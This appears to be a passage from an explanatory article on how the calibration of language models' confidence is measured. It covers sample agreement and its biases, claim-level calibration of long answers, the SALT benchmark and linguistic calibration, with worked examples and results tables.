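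| Samples | Probability | Chosen answer | Share of the three samples | Model's actual probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Canberra | 0.216 | Canberra | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 Canberra, 1 Sydney | 0.432 | Canberra | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 1 Canberra, 2 Sydney | 0.288 | Sydney | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 3 Sydney | 0.064 | Sydney | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The average share is 0.76, although neither answer has a probability above 0.6. An answer tends to win partly because it happened to come up more often than usual, which also raises its confidence.

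The remedy is to choose the answer with one set of samples and measure its share in another. This *held-out* confidence averages 0.53 in the example, lower than 0.6 because the answer chosen from the first set is sometimes "Sydney". Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore describe both methods as biased estimates of the probability of the model's most likely answer, with the held-out estimate biased downwards and the other upwards. Both biases shrink towards zero with more samples.

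The same-sample bias is the more harmful of the two, because the held-out share is still an unbiased estimate for the answer the evaluator actually chose. Suppose that, on questions like this one, answers with probability 0.6 are right 60 per cent of the time and answers with probability 0.4 are right 40 per cent of the time. The chosen answer is then right 53 per cent of the time, which equals the average held-out confidence. The same-sample confidence would make this calibrated model look overconfident by 0.23.

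With 50 samples the upward bias is much smaller. It is less than 0.01 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but if the two answers are equally likely, the larger group's share still averages 0.56.

### Fifteen comparisons with verbalized confidence

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested five commercial models on three sets of questions. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields, and PopQA has questions about people and things that are often obscure. For the held-out version, they chose the answer using 25 of the 50 samples, measured its share in the other 25, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They also asked the models for a percentage with every reply and averaged these percentages to get the verbalized confidence.

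| Questions and model | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | ECE, same samples | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| SimpleQA, Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| SimpleQA, Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
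| HLE, GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| HLE, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| HLE, Grok 4.20 | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HLE, Mistral Large | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| PopQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| PopQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
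| PopQA, Grok 4.20 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
| PopQA, Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

Held-out agreement has the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 cases. Verbalized confidence has the lowest in the other three, though the difference is only about 0.001 for Mistral Large on PopQA. When a reply gave no percentage, the researchers counted it as 100 per cent, which makes verbalized confidence look worse for an overconfident model if this happened often.

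Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA is the clearest exception. Its average same-sample agreement was 0.835, but its accuracy was 0.482. The difference of 0.353 equals the ECE, so agreement exceeded accuracy in nearly every confidence band. The model's stated percentages were much closer to its accuracy.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that Sem-ECE is useful even in these exceptions, because someone who relies on verbalized confidence alone has no outside reference to show that it is wrong. This argument is weak, because the outside reference is the graded accuracy, not the agreement. Anyone who has the grades can calculate the ECE of the verbalized confidence directly, as in the table.

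### What a lower ECE means here

The 12 results show that agreement tracked accuracy better than verbalized confidence did for these models and questions. They don't show that Sem-ECE measures calibration more accurately. ECE depends on the confidence being tested, so a lower value for agreement than for verbalized confidence reflects a difference between the two kinds of confidence.

The same applies to the two versions of agreement, held-out and same-sample. Held-out agreement had the lower ECE in all 15 cases, by 0.006 to 0.020. But all the models were overconfident, and slightly lowering an overconfident model's confidence reduces its ECE. The proof that held-out agreement has the lower ECE assumes that the model is overconfident on questions where the two leading answers are close. For an underconfident model, the same-sample version would have the advantage because it is biased upward.

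A lower ECE can even be further from the value the evaluator would get with unlimited samples. Suppose a model's two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the evaluator chooses the answer from 50 samples. Relative to 0.55, the same-sample confidence is on average about 0.020 too high, and the held-out confidence about 0.024 too low. For an overconfident model, the held-out version then gives the lower ECE but the larger error. According to Wang, Xiao and colleagues, this happens with 50 samples when the leading answer is between about 9 and 20 percentage points ahead. If the lead is smaller, the held-out version is closer to the unlimited-sample value, and if it is larger, the two versions hardly differ.

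Neither version can detect an error that a model repeats every time. If all 50 samples name Sydney as Australia's capital, both confidences are 1. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of agreement more precise but doesn't show whether the answer is correct. The same problem appears across HLE, where the models were right on 5 to 21 per cent of the questions but the ECE of held-out agreement was between 0.44 and 0.68. Agreement can also be too low when a question has several correct answers.

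Grouping adds errors. If 40 of 50 replies mean Canberra, agreement is 0.8. If the judge puts the 15 that read "Canberra, ACT" in a separate group, agreement falls to 0.5, though the replies haven't changed. Merging answers with different meanings raises agreement. GPT-5.4 did the grouping in these experiments and was also one of the five models under test.

Agreement also measures confidence in the most common answer, but a chatbot user normally gets a single reply. If that reply comes from a smaller group, the share of the largest group is the wrong confidence for it.

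### Base models are often calibrated over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (ICLR 2026) found, however, that agreement matches accuracy well for most *base models*. A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training called instruction tuning.

The researchers ran more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The evaluation drew 50 samples per question and used the share of samples in the largest group as the confidence, so it has the small upward bias of the same-sample method.

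Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration varied little with model size or with whether the answer was a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated, although they were less accurate.

This is surprising because nothing in the training refers to meanings. The proposed explanation is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused. Suppose that, on certain questions, a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.7 and a single alternative 0.3, but the first meaning is right only 60 per cent of the time. Training minimises log loss, so the part of the expected loss that depends on meaning is

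−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696

Suppose the model scaled down the probabilities of all wordings of the first meaning by the same factor, so that they summed to 0.6, and scaled up those of the alternative to sum to 0.4. The loss from choosing between meanings would fall to 0.673, and the loss from choosing among wordings with the same meaning would not change. A model that no such rescaling can improve must be calibrated.

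A language model can only make this adjustment token by token. To reduce the total probability of all the ways of saying "Paris", it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before any answer exists. The network must therefore be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among meanings, though it does not need to know the right answer.

Only part of the explanation is proven. The paper proves that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. It also proves that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model can predict, at every point in the text, how its answers will divide among meanings. It is still an assumption, though a plausible one, that training finds all the easy improvements.

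The researchers tested the explanation by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers directly from a GSM8K question. The models were usually well calibrated where the add-ons succeeded. Both the add-on's predictions and the model's calibration were poor for step-by-step reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

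The result has two important limits. The first is that instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes this to instruction tuning in general, but a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the effect depends on the tuning method. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version with additional preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers. Unlike preference training, imitation training minimises log loss, as the original training does.

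The other limit is step-by-step reasoning, where the final answer is hard to predict from the question. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a weak lead. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the right answer, the confidence is 0.6. That is too low if the user sees the most common answer, but it is exactly the chance that one of those samples, picked at random, is right.

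The explanation also applies only to questions like those in the training text. The researchers expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because text on the web often repeats the misconceptions its questions elicit. Today's assistants have had extensive further training and often reason before they answer, so their calibration has to be tested rather than inferred from that of base models.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

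A generated biography may contain 30 facts, and two samples will rarely agree on all of them, so grouping whole answers by meaning doesn't work. Claim-level evaluation splits the text into claims that each contain one fact, and gives each claim its own confidence and correctness label. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* calls a model calibrated at this level if, among claims with confidence c, a fraction c are true. In its experiments, GPT-4o split the responses into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google Search results.

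An evaluator can estimate the confidence in a claim from other samples. Suppose a model writes ten more biographies of the same person. Four support the claim that she was born in Vienna, one gives another city and five don't mention her birthplace. The confidence is 4/10 = 0.4 if the evaluator counts all ten samples, or 4/5 = 0.8 if it ignores those that don't mention her birthplace. The evaluator can also ask the model about each claim directly and use either the probability of the word "True" or a rating from 0 to 10.

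The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics.

| Confidence in a claim | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support it | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 |
| Same, ignoring samples that don't mention it | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 |
| Probability of "True", claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.143 | 0.698 |
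| Probability of "True", with context | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 |

Samples that don't mention a claim are informative. Ignoring them raised ECE for all three small models and on all three datasets in the paper's main comparison, probably because a model seldom contradicts a detail it has invented, and most other samples just leave it out. The rating has the lowest ECE on LongFact but is among the worst there at separating true claims from false ones.

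Errors on single claims can cancel within a response. With the probability of "True" in context, Mistral 7B's ECE on biographies was 0.083 for responses and 0.248 for claims. Suppose half the claims in every response are dates with confidence 0.9, the other half are occupations with confidence 0.5, and 70 per cent of each kind are true. A typical response then has an average confidence of 0.7 and a score of 0.7, even though the confidence for each kind of claim is off by 0.2. A reader who wants to check the doubtful statements would notice that error.

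### Omissions, dependence and splitting errors

Claim-level precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, doesn't account for omissions. A biography with only two claims, both true, has a precision of 100 per cent, while one with 15 true claims out of 20 has 75 per cent, although it tells the reader far more. Recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, does account for omissions, but it requires a complete list of those facts, which rarely exists for open-ended questions. Claim-level confidence has the same gap as precision, since only claims in the answer receive a confidence score.

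Calibrated probabilities for individual claims also don't determine how likely the whole answer is to be right. An answer might make ten claims, each with a calibrated 90 per cent probability of being true. If the claims were independent, the probability that all ten were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If they were all true or all false together, for example because they all described either the right person or someone else with the same name, it would be 0.9. Other kinds of dependence could reduce it to zero.

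Because of this dependence, an evaluator who estimates the margin of error should resample whole biographies rather than single claims.

How finely an evaluator splits the text into claims can change whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model answers, "Canberra is a planned inland city in Australia. It has been the capital since 1950." The first sentence is true and the second is false, because parliament moved there in 1927. If each sentence counts as one claim, half of the claims are true. If the first sentence is split into three claims (planned, inland and in Australia), three quarters are true. With a confidence of 0.6 for every claim, the signed gap is +0.10 under the first split and −0.15 under the second. Pooling claims across responses also gives long responses more weight than short ones.

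### Tasks with known parts

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids errors in splitting and judging answers by using tasks with only one correct answer. Its benchmark, *SALT*, uses programs to generate long problems, such as multiplying large matrices, working out the output of code, or replacing every letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The programs also compute the answers, so the evaluator knows the correct value of every part in advance. The main analysis covers six tasks with more than 50,000 parts and over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

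A part can be a single item, such as one matrix entry, or a line, such as a row of the matrix. It counts as right only if it exactly matches the part at the same position in the correct answer. This removes the need for a judge, but an omission shifts every later part out of position. If the correct sequence is 4, 7, 9, 2 and the model leaves out the 4, all three remaining numbers count as errors. This may partly explain why average precision on the simple DNA task was only 37.8 per cent. Amit and colleagues also tried more flexible matching of the sequences, which changed the results for some tasks, but they consider strict matching more realistic.

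SALT confirms that the parts of a long answer depend on each other. When 15 per cent of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the following items were right. Hard problems and shifted positions could also produce this pattern, so SALT also reports a controlled experiment on the DNA task. The researchers changed letters in the model's own partial answer and had it regenerate a later letter. Replacing right letters with wrong ones lowered the accuracy of the later letter, even though its correct value doesn't depend on the other letters. Correcting wrong letters raised the accuracy, but by less.

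Confidence was much better at picking out bad lines than bad items. For many models, the AUROC among items in the same answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Pooling items from all answers can hide this problem, because the pooled AUROC is also high when confidence only separates easy answers from hard ones.

In SALT, reasoning models and step-by-step prompts raised precision by 78 per cent and improved ECE by 61 per cent compared with matching models that don't reason, but made the ranking worse, lowering AUROC by 23 per cent. The higher precision statistically explained the gain in ECE. The ranking may be worse because the confidence comes only from the final answer. Once a model has worked out a result, right or wrong, it may copy that result with a token probability close to 1.

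The improvement in ECE seems to contradict *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where reasoning harmed calibration. But that paper measured confidence by unadjusted agreement between samples, whereas Amit and colleagues mostly used token probabilities and recalibrated their confidence scores with whichever method worked best before calculating ECE. Their ECE figures therefore show how well calibrated the scores can be after recalibration, not how well a user could trust the raw scores.

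SALT has exact labels, but it removes the freedom of wording that makes free text hard to score, so a confidence method that works on its matrices and DNA sequences may not work on biographies. SALT's ranking of confidence methods agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro.

### Forecasts made by a reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. A person reads a long answer and later uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

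In their main test, the researchers turned quiz questions into requests for a paragraph. One was about a famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. If the paragraph gives *Treasure Island* as the answer with 70 per cent confidence, the reader should forecast a probability of about 0.7 for that answer, and ECE compares such forecasts with the right answers. This method doesn't require splitting the paragraph into claims, and the paragraph can express confidence in words, such as "I am fairly sure". An omission can also count against the model, because a paragraph that never mentions the book gives the reader no basis for the right forecast.

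This definition also provides a training target. Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it in two steps:

1. They sampled several paragraphs per request and had another model merge them into a summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained the model to write such summaries directly.
2. They rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule.

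The table compares accuracy and ECE after each step with those of the same base model trained only to be factual. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, which were not part of the training.

| Test | Trained for factuality | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
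| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, single claims | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The factual model's ECE equals its error rate in every row. On TriviaQA, for example, 36.7 per cent of the answers were wrong and the ECE was 0.367. The two match when every forecast is close to 100 per cent, so readers evidently found almost no reason for doubt in the factual model's text. Most of the improvement therefore comes from simply including confidence statements, which the first step does. The second step lowers ECE by a further 0.035 to 0.058.

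On TriviaQA, Band and colleagues' reliability diagrams show forecasts that cover a wide range and stay close to the diagonal, so the low ECE does not come from giving every answer the same confidence.

The biography results are harder to interpret because they are based on claims in the text rather than readers' forecasts. Claude 2 split the text into claims and converted phrases such as "I believe" into probabilities, using a list from a study of how people interpret such phrases. The researchers attribute part of the gain in accuracy to the trained models making less precise claims, which are more often true. For example, "She worked in the car industry" is more likely to be true than a claim that names the company and year, but it is less useful.

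Linguistic calibration always depends on the reader. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time when it writes "fairly sure", a reader who takes the phrase to mean 0.7 makes calibrated forecasts, while one who takes it to mean 0.9 is overconfident by 0.2. The experiments largely avoided this difficulty because many of the confidence statements were explicit percentages. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. Real readers combine a text with their own knowledge, and may trust its percentages more or less than these readers did.
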